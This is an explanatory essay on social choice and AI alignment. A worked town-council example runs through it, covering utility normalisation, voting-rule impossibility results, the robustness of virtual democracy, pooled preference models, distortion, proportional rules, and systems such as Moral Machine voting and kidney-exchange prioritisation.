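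They would instead normalise once, over all the options a decision-maker might face. This lets the stakes vary between decisions, so Ruth can care a lot about road safety and very little about benches. Normalising this way also requires a rough idea of how each option compares with everything else the town might do. A preference model could estimate this for proposals that nobody has been asked about, though its predictions tend to be weakest for unfamiliar options.

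Normalisation may also remove a real difference in strength of feeling. If Chloe cares four times as much as Ana and Ben, perhaps because her children have nowhere else to play, the council would build the playground if it simply added up everyone's utilities. It might still cap her influence for fairness, so that nobody could dominate every decision by having extreme preferences. Or it might hold that there is no fact about who cares more. Both positions can lead to the same formula, but only the second makes it unnecessary to find out how much Chloe cares.

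### Treating disagreement as error

A different approach treats aggregation as Bayesian inference, the statistical method of updating beliefs in the light of evidence. It assumes that there is one best set of preferences for the town, *U*\*, and that the residents' votes *V* are noisy evidence about it:

p(*U*\* given *V*) ∝ p(*V* given *U*\*) × p(*U*\*).

The first term on the right describes how people would vote if *U*\* were correct. The second is the prior, which is how plausible *U*\* was before anyone voted. If each rescaled score equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with the same spread for everyone, and every *U*\* was equally plausible beforehand, the most probable *U*\* is the average of the scores. That gives 0.67 for the shelter, 0.68 for the lane and 0.33 for the playground.

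This approach makes a designer's assumptions easy to inspect. For example, the designer can choose a prior under which any *U*\* that violates basic rights is extremely improbable. The designer can also model several groups of residents, each with its own values.

But the modeller still has to choose the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open, now by making assumptions about error. If the modeller assumes that Chloe's answers have twice the error variance of the others', she gets half the weight, and the shelter wins. Simple versions also assume that people's errors are independent, but neighbours may make the same errors if they have read the same leaflet.

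The approach suits questions that have a right answer, such as how many people would use the lane. It is less suitable when Ana wants a shelter because she waits for the bus and Chloe wants a playground because she has children. Neither has made a mistake that the other's vote could correct. A model with several groups can represent this conflict, but the council still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

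### Which preferences to count

Some preferences may deserve no weight. Armstrong's agenda would keep a person's cruel wishes in that person's own utility function, but he has suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences before combining different people's functions. In his later work, Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.

Armstrong says there are strong game-theoretic reasons for removing them. One is probably that a spiteful person could otherwise cancel someone else's vote. Suppose a fourth resident wants the opposite of whatever Ana wants. His rescaled scores are 0, 0.4 and 1. Added to Ana's, they total 1 for every project, so the decision depends only on Ben and Chloe.

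Concern for others can also distort the total. Suppose the council has found a common unit and must choose between plan A, worth 10 to Omar and nothing to Ruth, and plan B, worth 6 to Ruth and nothing to Omar. If both care only about themselves, plan A wins by 10 to 6. But if Omar cares about Ruth's benefit as much as his own, he gives plan A 10 and plan B 6, and plan B wins by 12 to 10 because Ruth's benefit is counted twice. Omar would have got the plan he prefers, even taking her interests into account, if he had hidden his concern for her.

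The council could avoid this by counting only preferences about a person's own life. But if Omar cared twice as much about Ruth's benefit as about his own, he would give plan A 10 and plan B 12, and both residents would prefer plan B. A count of personal benefits would still choose plan A, against their unanimous wishes. Filtering can therefore violate Harsanyi's third assumption when that assumption is applied to people's actual preferences. Filtering would also ignore the wishes of residents without children who want the town to have a playground.

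Filtering is also hard to do. Ben may rank the playground last because of the noise or because he dislikes the families who would use it, and his ranking doesn't show which. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists anti-social preferences among the problems that supporters of preference-based alignment acknowledge.

Some cases are borderline even when people's motives are known. A resident who wants a negligent landlord fined wants someone else to be worse off, but many people would call this a wish for justice. Armstrong mentions other options, including giving moral preferences priority, adding human rights as fixed rules and limiting people's ability to copy themselves. A short list of rights may be easier to defend than a filter, because it restricts what the council may do without requiring it to judge each resident's motives.

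### Asking people which values are wiser

Another option is to ask people how their values fit together. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method for doing this with advice from chatbots. It defines a value as a criterion that someone uses to make a choice and that matters for more than practical reasons. For example, when you pick a restaurant for meeting an old friend, whether it allows the intimacy you want from the friendship counts as a value, but whether it is open doesn't.

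In this method, a chatbot first interviews people about a specific request for advice and writes "values cards" that describe what each person thinks matters in that situation. Participants then see pairs of cards and judge whether one value is wiser than the other in that context. Finally, the software combines these judgements into a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one card to another means that people consider the second wiser. The values that people judge wisest rank highest for that context, and different values may rank highest for a different request.

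Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three requests chosen to be divisive, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert.

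These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject, but they measure only what people thought of the process and the graph. The researchers left training a chatbot on the graph for later work, so the results don't show how one would behave.

The cards may also show agreement that political labels hide. The question on one card about abortion was whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. On another, it was whether the chatbot could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A single reply could do both. The town can't combine its options so easily because it can afford only one project. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach isn't best suited to situations that are fundamentally about winners and losers.

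### Choosing a rule by a rule

Residents also have preferences about how to settle their conflicts. Some may think everyone should count equally, and others that people who live nearest should count for more. The organisers of a food-donation system asked the people involved how much each group should count. Their answers also differed, so somebody had to choose how to combine them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge a rule purely by the project it would produce. Counting first choices produces the shelter, range normalisation produces the lane, and raw totals produce the playground. If they choose between these rules by counting first choices, Ana and Ben outvote Chloe and counting first choices wins. If they use range normalisation, range normalisation wins by 2.05 to 2.00. If they use raw totals, Chloe's 100 points make raw totals win. Each rule wins when it is used to count the vote,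 so a vote can't decide between them until somebody has chosen how to count it.

Another vote on how to run the previous one doesn't help, because it needs a rule too. Armstrong faces a similar regress when combining one person's preferences, and stops it by fixing a standard method that the person's meta-preferences can then adjust. A council could likewise start with a default rule and let residents change it by a procedure announced in advance. It could also settle the rule before anyone knows which projects will come up, so that Ana has less reason to favour whichever rule produces a shelter. Residents may accept a rule more readily if nobody designed it to produce a particular result, though neither remedy proves that the rule is right. The moral graph also needs a default, since its designers chose to ask which value is wiser and decided how to turn the answers into a ranking.

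### Personalising instead of combining

Some decisions may not require combining people's preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that chatbots should adapt to each user. If 60% of the people who rate answers prefer direct ones and 40% prefer carefully qualified ones, training on the combined ratings produces a direct chatbot that suits the 40% badly. Someone who is also in the minority on length, formality and technical detail gets a chatbot that suits them badly in several ways.

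Gârbacea claims that personalisation can help people with minority tastes without making anybody else worse off, citing gains of 15–30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. The argument is strong when one person's answer affects nobody else. For example, if Omar wants equations and Ruth wants analogies, there is no reason to give them both the same mixture.

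A strong objection to personalised systems is that they could become better at manipulating people by using the arguments and emotional appeals that work on each user. They could also keep people comfortable in their current opinions. Gârbacea accepts these risks but points out that a single chatbot for everyone also influences people. In one study the paper cites, prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

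Another objection is that regulators would find it harder to hold developers to common standards if everyone had a different chatbot. In response, Gârbacea proposes limiting what developers may personalise. They could freely adapt tone, length and technical level. Sensitive topics would need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people would have to be the same for everyone.

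A system can also adapt to groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a society as several groups that agree on how well each option serves each value but weight the values differently. For train journeys, everyone might agree which route is cheapest and which is fastest, while one group cares more about cost and another about speed. The number of groups can range from one, which gives a single compromise for everyone, to one per person, which gives full personalisation. The researchers select groupings that predict each member's choices well while keeping the groups distinct.

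A journey planner could offer each of these groups a different route. The council can't do the same with its budget, because everyone gets whichever project it builds. It could sometimes divide the money or take turns, building a shelter this year and a playground next year, but a new road or a transplanted kidney can't be shared this way. Gârbacea's limits on personalisation also need a collective decision, because people disagree about what counts as harm to others. The paper suggests setting them through open deliberation and procedures that people can challenge.

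## Voting with predicted preferences

Adding up scores gave Ana, Ben and Chloe the playground or the lane, depending on the scale. If the council uses only their rankings, they get the shelter. Ana and Ben both rank the shelter first, the lane second and the playground last, and Chloe ranks them in the opposite order. A majority therefore prefers the shelter to each of the other projects. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, also picks the shelter, with 4 points against 3 for the lane and 2 for the playground.

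With rankings, the council doesn't have to compare how strongly different people feel, and Chloe gains no extra influence by scoring out of 100. Predicting rankings also takes fewer answers. But rankings don't show how little Ben would lose if he got the lane.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

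- The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a similar theorem applies to rules that only pick a winner, so the council can't avoid the problem by doing without a full ranking.

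Under the Borda count, other options can affect how the group ranks A and B. Suppose the council adds two slightly worse versions of the lane, and all three residents rank them just below the original. The lane now beats the shelter by 9 points to 8, although no resident has changed how they rank the two. Software can rank hundreds of options, so whoever compiles the list could change the winner by adding near-copies.

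Majority comparisons avoid this but can be inconsistent. If Ana's order were shelter > lane > playground, Ben's lane > playground > shelter, and Chloe's playground > shelter > lane, the shelter would beat the lane, the lane would beat the playground, and the playground would beat the shelter, each by two votes to one.

Better predictions would not remove this limit, because Arrow's theorem applies even when the rule has everyone's exact ranking. But the theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it does not exclude a weighted sum of utilities, which needs a common scale for comparing people's utilities. The theorem also requires the rule to work for every set of rankings, and in some decisions only certain rankings occur. If residents disagree only about how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority comparisons never form a cycle.

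In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. This holds for any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, allows at least three options to win and has no dictator. For example, if Chloe moves the lane above the playground, the lane and the shelter tie on 4 Borda points. If the council breaks ties alphabetically, she gets the lane instead of the shelter, her last choice.

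In a virtual democracy, the software fills in Chloe's ballot, so to manipulate the vote she would have to answer the software's earlier questions falsely. When answering, she might not know which projects would come up, and a false answer could distort her predicted votes for years. This makes lying riskier, but a resident who wants lower spending on everything could still safely exaggerate that preference.

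### Which rules withstand wrong predictions

Suppose 60% of residents prefer the shelter to the lane, and the software predicts every resident's vote with 70% accuracy. The expected share of predicted votes for the shelter is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

If the errors are independent, the shelter wins a majority of the predicted votes about 78% of the time in a town of 100 people and 99.7% of the time in a town of 1,000. Mediocre predictions of individual preferences can therefore produce a reliable group decision.

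Now suppose the software misreads 30% of the shelter's supporters but only 5% of the lane's. The shelter's predicted share falls to

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44.

The shelter now gets a predicted majority only 4% of the time with 100 residents, and less than once in a million times with 1,000, so adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. Yet the software's overall accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%, and a council that checked only accuracy would think the predictions had improved. The council needs to measure the error rates for supporters and opponents separately, by asking some residents how they would vote. It could then recover the true share of supporters as (0.44 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.05), which is 0.60.

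Errors can be lopsided like this even when the software is equally good at predicting everyone. Kahng, Lee and colleagues analysed such errors in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They assume each voter has a true ranking, and the software predicts any other ranking with probability proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the predictions are noisier. Under this model, the software often swaps options next to each other in someone's ranking, and rarely swaps options far apart.

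Suppose there are six projects, and φ is set so that the software swaps neighbouring options 30% of the time. The 60% who prefer the shelter rank it first and the lane second, while the other 40% rank the lane first and the shelter last. The software then reverses the order of the two for 30% of the shelter's supporters but only about 4% of the lane's, so it predicts that 43% of people prefer the shelter.

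Kahng and colleagues use an election of this kind to prove that a large family of voting rules, those that follow the majority comparisons whenever the comparisons form a consistent ranking, is not robust to prediction errors. Even when the true majorities are large, the predicted result can be almost certain to differ from the true one. For the Borda count, they prove that if one option's average score is moderately ahead of another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The results differ because swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot changes their Borda scores by only one point each, but reverses that person's whole vote in the majority comparison between them.

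However, a rule robust to prediction errors may still give a result the majority doesn't want. In the six-project example, the true rankings give the lane an average of 4.4 Borda points and the shelter 3.0, so the Borda count would choose the lane even with perfect predictions, although 60% of residents prefer the shelter. Someone who thinks the majority should prevail has more reason to correct the predictions than to switch to the Borda count.

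Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options. The Borda count made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less, and at higher noise its mistakes were mostly between options with similar scores. They didn't simulate the majority rules, and the elections in which those rules fail were constructed for the proof, so we don't know how often those rules would fail in practice. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) only conjectures that the Borda count is the most stable ranked voting method. Close elections are fragile in any case. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) identifies many real winners who could easily have lost after a few random changes to the votes.

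The proof for the Borda count assumes that the software's errors about different voters are independent. Digital twins probably violate this assumption, because one language model plays all of them. In the trust game, for example, the twins' average was close to the model's own default. If each predicted vote has variance *v* and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the predicted share among *n* voters is

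*v*[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

In the 54% example, *v* is 0.21. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error stays at about 10 percentage points even in a city of a million people, the same as for 20 independent predictions. If the shared error follows a normal distribution, the predicted vote shows the shelter's true majority only about 65% of the time. Predicting more residents' votes would not help, but asking some residents how they would vote would reveal the shared error.

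### One model fitted to everyone's choices

Developers often fit one model to everyone's comparisons rather than one per person, and they usually do so when training chatbots. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks the options as an election by Borda count would.

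The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option that wins more comparisons must have a higher score. Among Ana, Ben and Chloe, the shelter wins two-thirds of its comparisons, the lane half and the playground a third, so the scores rank them in that order, which is also their Borda order.

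Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers utility by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the rest. Average utility rises by 3.2 points, but the pooled model learns not to mention the grants because most comparisons favour answers that leave them out.

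The pooled ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. Otherwise the two can differ, even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons that don't record who made them. They also note that the Borda count tends to give little weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the students who need grants, but it limits the influence of a small group with dangerous wishes.

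They suggest learning a range of possible scores for each option, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Two models that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% and 20% of the time, while their accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A council could use such ranges to find the projects that residents disagree about most and ask more questions about them.

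### When a pooled model overrules everyone

A pooled model that gives each option its own score respects unanimous preferences, because an option that everyone prefers to another also gets more Borda points. Most models instead calculate scores from the options' features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley-Terry models and many similar ones then fail basic requirements of social choice theory, including the requirement to rank A above B if everyone does.

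For example, suppose the council describes four projects by how much they benefit bus users and cyclists. Sixty residents give the benefit to bus users a weight of 3 and the benefit to cyclists a weight of −1, perhaps because they resent losing road space. The other forty have the opposite weights. All of them answer every comparison according to their own utilities, and the software fits one weighted sum to everyone's answers.

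| Project | Benefit to bus users | Benefit to cyclists | Utility for the 60 | Utility for the 40 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 2 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 0.34 |
| Plain bench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bench with timetable and bike hook | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Lane | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −0.26 |

Everyone prefers the better bench to the plain one, but the pooled model ranks the plain bench higher. The shelter beats the plain bench 60–40, and the lane loses to it 40–60. The shelter provides twice as much of its benefit as the lane does, so the weight on bus users (0.17) that reproduces these results is smaller in magnitude than the weight on cyclists (−0.26). Adding a little of both benefits therefore lowers a project's score. The two benches are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely reduces the model's accuracy.

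The council could avoid this error by fitting a model to each resident and counting the predicted votes. If it needs a single model, it could use a different fitting method. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* adapts a voting rule to such models to guarantee the requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than the standard fit, but how to run it efficiently with many options is still unknown.

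### How much benefit a voting rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm from aggregating comparisons by the distortion of the rule used. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility of what the rule chooses. With a distortion of 2, people could get half the average utility they might have had. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The model multiplies utility gaps by a number β, so choices follow preferences more reliably when β is higher.

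Suppose β is 5. Just under 20% of residents need a ramp, which they rate 1, and they rate every other project 0. The rest rate the ramp 0 and every other project 0.1. The ramp has an average utility of about 0.20 and the other projects 0.08, but every comparison between two projects splits 50–50. This is because people choose the project they prefer 99% of the time when the utility gap is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.1. The gap is ten times as large for people who need the ramp, but their choices are only about four times as far from 50–50. If each person answers one question, no voting rule can distinguish the ramp from the other projects, however many people take part.

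Gölz and colleagues prove that the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee in this setting, when there are many options, is

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number:

| β | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
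| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for the Borda count may be better than its upper limit, but for large β it is still at least about twice the best possible guarantee. These figures are also worst cases, so the council can't use them to estimate how much it would lose on an ordinary decision. Random hesitation helps because it reveals something about how strongly people feel. If people always chose their favourite, the Borda count's distortion would have no limit.

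The maximal lotteries rule achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. If one project beats all the others, it is certain to win. In the three-way cycle above, each project has a one-in-three chance. Residents might accept a random draw between similar projects but object to one that decided whether their street got a ramp.

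Chatbot developers must also keep the new model close to the original during training. Gölz and colleagues show that, under this constraint, the distortion of the usual method can grow exponentially with β, while a version of maximal lotteries keeps its guarantee. The usual method does badly because a pooled model fits the most common comparisons best. A council could run into the same problem if nearly all its comparisons involved the shelter and the shelter then became too expensive. The pooled model might rank the lane and the playground in the wrong order, because residents had rarely compared the two directly.

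These results are a good reason to record who gave which answer. With enough comparisons from one person, a Bradley-Terry model can recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and the council could then find the ramp by adding up everyone's utilities. But this works only if β is the same for everyone, which assumes that people's utilities are on a common scale. A resident who answers hesitantly would seem to care less than a decisive neighbour who feels the same.

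### Minorities over many decisions

Even with perfect predictions, a minority can lose every vote. If 51% of residents always want the same thing, majority voting gives them every project. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that take earlier decisions into account. In each round, voters approve one or more options. If a group of 40% of voters agrees on at least one option in every round, at least 40% of the decisions should satisfy members of that group.

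One such rule, sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of one unit, which its supporters share equally. Suppose six residents always want a bus project and four always want a cycling project. A bus project adds 0.17 to each supporter's load, and a cycling project adds 0.25. Each year, the rule picks the project that would leave each of its supporters with the lowest total load. The bus users win the first year (0.17 against 0.25), the cyclists the second (0.25 against 0.33) and the bus users the third (0.33 against 0.50). The fourth year is a tie, and whichever group loses the tie-break wins the fifth. After five years the bus users have three projects and the cyclists two.

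A rule that decides one round at a time, without information about later rounds, can miss opportunities. Chandak and colleagues give an example with seven rounds and seven voters. Five voters agree throughout, and the other two agree with each other only in the first two rounds. Sequential Phragmén gives the five their choice in the first five rounds, then gives each of the other two their choice in one of the last two. Giving the pair their choice in the first two rounds and the five theirs in the rest would have left the five just as well off, and each of the pair would have had two decisions they liked instead of one.

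Proportional approval voting avoids this by choosing all the decisions together. It counts a voter's first satisfactory decision as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, then picks the set of decisions with the highest total. It needs everyone's votes in advance, which is usually impractical, but software that predicts votes could supply them for a whole year's list of projects. The calculation can be slow, so Chandak and colleagues left out elections with more than 10,000 voters.

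They tested these rules on ballots from American elections, treating the offices and ballot measures in each district as a series of decisions. In Colorado and in Shasta County, California, proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more equally than the ordinary method of picking the most popular option each time, and average satisfaction hardly fell. However, the voters had cast their ballots under the ordinary method and might have voted differently under another one.

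Chandak and colleagues also tested virtual voters, using the self-driving-car judgements from the Moral Machine. They trained a separate model for each of 197 countries, and a combined model on 100 judgements from each country. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model voted for its favourite of 100 options. The combined model chose the option with the most votes in 84% of rounds, so including the same number of judgements from each country had not given countries a proportional share of the decisions. The proportional rules produced a more equal result and left the less satisfied countries better off.

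The researchers picked options that the countries' models disagreed about, because the models mostly agreed on randomly chosen ones. They also used predicted preferences to measure each country's satisfaction, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have been happier. Chandak and colleagues describe it as a starting point for research and warn against using it to justify automating moral decisions.

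No proportional rule can remove the incentive to lie. If Omar knows that a popular library extension will pass without his support, he can pretend not to want it. The rule then doesn't count the extension against his share of influence, so he has more say in the next decision. Proportionality is also a poor principle for some decisions. It makes sense for a town to build a cyclists' project two years in five, but a hospital shouldn't allocate 10% of its kidneys by a discriminatory rule just because 10% of voters favour it.

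### Voting for people who are absent

Rules that track voters' satisfaction over time also have trouble with low turnout. If a resident misses several votes and the software records no approvals, sequential Phragmén counts none of those decisions as satisfying that resident, who then returns with extra influence. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each voter a delegate that votes only when the voter is absent. The delegate learns from the voter's earlier votes by logistic regression and can't pass its vote to anyone else.

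They tested the idea on 20 simulated voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who chose between five options in each of 50 rounds. Absences generally lengthened the longest run of decisions that a voter disliked, and under some rules they made influence less equal. In most settings, delegates brought both measures close to their full-turnout levels. The results stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, which left the delegates too few votes to learn from.

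Under ordinary approval voting, the minority sometimes won because enough members of the majority were absent. If every absentee had a delegate, the minority would lose those occasional wins, so a town that introduced delegates without a proportional rule could leave its minority worse off.

The simulation was a favourable test for the delegates. The simulated voters decided by a weighted sum of features plus a little noise, and the delegates fitted a weighted sum too. The voters' preferences never changed, and their absences were unrelated to what they wanted. In a real town, parents might miss meetings just when they have new reasons to want a playground, and their delegates would keep voting as before.

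### Proxies that vote repeatedly

In Sammy Martin's proposal for repeated voting, everyone always has a proxy. The software would train each proxy on the person's actions and stated approval, and try to separate biases from what the person wants. Martin hoped that voting repeatedly until there was a clear winner would make the outcome depend less on the quirks of any one voting method. He accepted that the proposal would still make normative assumptions, such as counting everyone's preferences equally, and that it would not solve the problem of inferring one person's preferences.

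Repeated voting could help the town of 100 residents described at the start. Forty people want the shelter, 35 the playground and 25 the lane, and the playground and lane supporters all rank the shelter last. If each proxy votes for one project, the shelter wins the first round. The playground supporters' proxies could then switch to the lane, their second choice, which would win by 60 to 40. The lane also beats each of the other projects in a majority comparison.

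But the lane's proxies have just as much reason to switch to the playground. If they switch first, the playground wins by 60 to 40, although 65 residents prefer the lane to it. If both groups switch at the same time, the shelter stays ahead with 40 votes, and the two groups could keep swapping places indefinitely. The outcome can therefore depend on the order in which the proxies switch, which the designer has to choose.

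Martin pointed to earlier research on repeated voting but left the question of which voting methods would work with trained proxies to future experiments, probably with purely artificial agents. Such experiments could test whether the votes stop changing between rounds and how often they settle on an option like the lane, but not whether the proxies represent people accurately. If the software has wrongly predicted the preferences of many of the shelter's supporters, their proxies will pursue the wrong project in every round.

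## Systems built and tested so far

Martin left his trained proxies to future experiments, but other researchers have built systems that turn people's answers into a recommended decision. None of the systems described here decides anything unaided. The largest, for self-driving cars, has run only on recorded and simulated dilemmas. The one closest to everyday use suggests which organisations should get donated food, and a member of staff makes the choice.

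### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 visitors had made on the Moral Machine website. In each comparison a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which of two groups will die. The features record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 character types, including pregnant women, male executives and dogs.

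The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each visitor's answers and averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights. For each dilemma, the software uses the average weights to score every possible outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

Once the average model has replaced the individual models, the choice between common voting rules provably makes no difference, because counting first choices, the Borda count and majority comparisons all accept the outcome with the highest score. The proof relies on the fact that if the average model scores the lane higher than the shelter, every ranking with the lane above the shelter is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

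Real voters may not fit this pattern. In the town of 100 residents described at the start, 40 people rank the projects shelter, lane, playground, and nobody ranks them lane, shelter, playground, which favours the shelter. But 25 rank them lane, playground, shelter, and nobody ranks them shelter, playground, lane, which favours the lane. This conflict let counting first choices pick the shelter while majority comparisons picked the lane. Averaging replaces the residents with an imaginary electorate in which the rules can't disagree, so it doesn't settle which rule is right.

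On 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers compared the average model's choice with a Borda count of rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. So averaging lost little compared with the Borda count, though the test didn't cover other voting rules. These figures don't measure the system's accuracy, because both methods combine the same models and would agree just as often if those models were wrong about the visitors.

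Nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would choose in a new dilemma, so the researchers tested the learning step on simulated voters. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the learned models produced the right winner 84% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 75% and 88%. Doubling the number of voters, with ten features, raised the 84% to 89%. Real visitors gave about 14 answers each, and the real model has 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models, but they point to later work on the same data that predicted people's choices better by also using other visitors' answers.

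Some visitors may also have known little about the dilemmas or answered in a hurry. The researchers expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when the software combines the models, but averaging would not remove errors that many visitors share.

The researchers also acknowledge that the features are contentious. The model has to give some weight to a victim's sex and profession, because the website varied them, and it can't account for a small chance of a minor injury, because every victim on the website is certain to die.

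*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the system uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Edmond Awad, who helped run the Moral Machine and build the voting system, had said that the website's original purpose was purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that society's opinion is the best available substitute for moral facts while ethicists disagree. That is a reasonable defence of taking a vote, but a weaker defence of using this one, because its participants thought they were answering a quiz about their opinions.

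Chandak and colleagues cite a further criticism, that such systems give too much weight to majorities. For example, if 60% of voters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −1, the average is 0.2, so the software follows the 60% whenever that feature decides the outcome.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange finds patients who can swap donors. Software already does the matching in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and committees often set the priorities it uses. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried getting the priorities from the public instead in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

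They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics of a patient ought to count. Eighty named age, 53 named behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 named general health. The question had used age as an example, which probably raised its total. Another 289 workers then compared eight invented patients, two at a time, in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's 8,092 answers:

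| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, drinks rarely, has had skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, drinks rarely, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drinks heavily, has had skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, drinks rarely, has had skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
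| Aged 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, drinks heavily, has had skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

No vote takes place, but everyone compared every pair, so the weights put the patients in the same order as a Borda count would.

The software uses these weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, then looks among all the matchings of that size for the one with the highest total weight. If one set of swaps would treat three people and another would treat two, it always picks the three, whoever they are.

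This restriction matters because the other seven weights in the table add up to 0.48. Without it, software that maximised total weight would give a kidney to one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks rather than give kidneys to seven other patients, one of each remaining kind. None of the workers had expressed that preference, because every question asked them to choose between two individuals.

Noothigattu and colleagues make a related objection, that if people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient does nine times as much good. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry and tested it by replacing the weights with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The software matched almost the same kinds of patients as before. The objection is right about what the weights mean, but when they are used to break ties,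 their exact values matter little as long as their order stays the same.

To see who would gain and lose, the researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62% of the patients who joined the exchange were matched, with or without the weights. All eight kinds of patient had about the same chance of a match without the weights, but with them, patients of the kind in the first row were matched nearly twice as often as those in the last. Almost all of the difference came from pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps, so the weights changed little for them.

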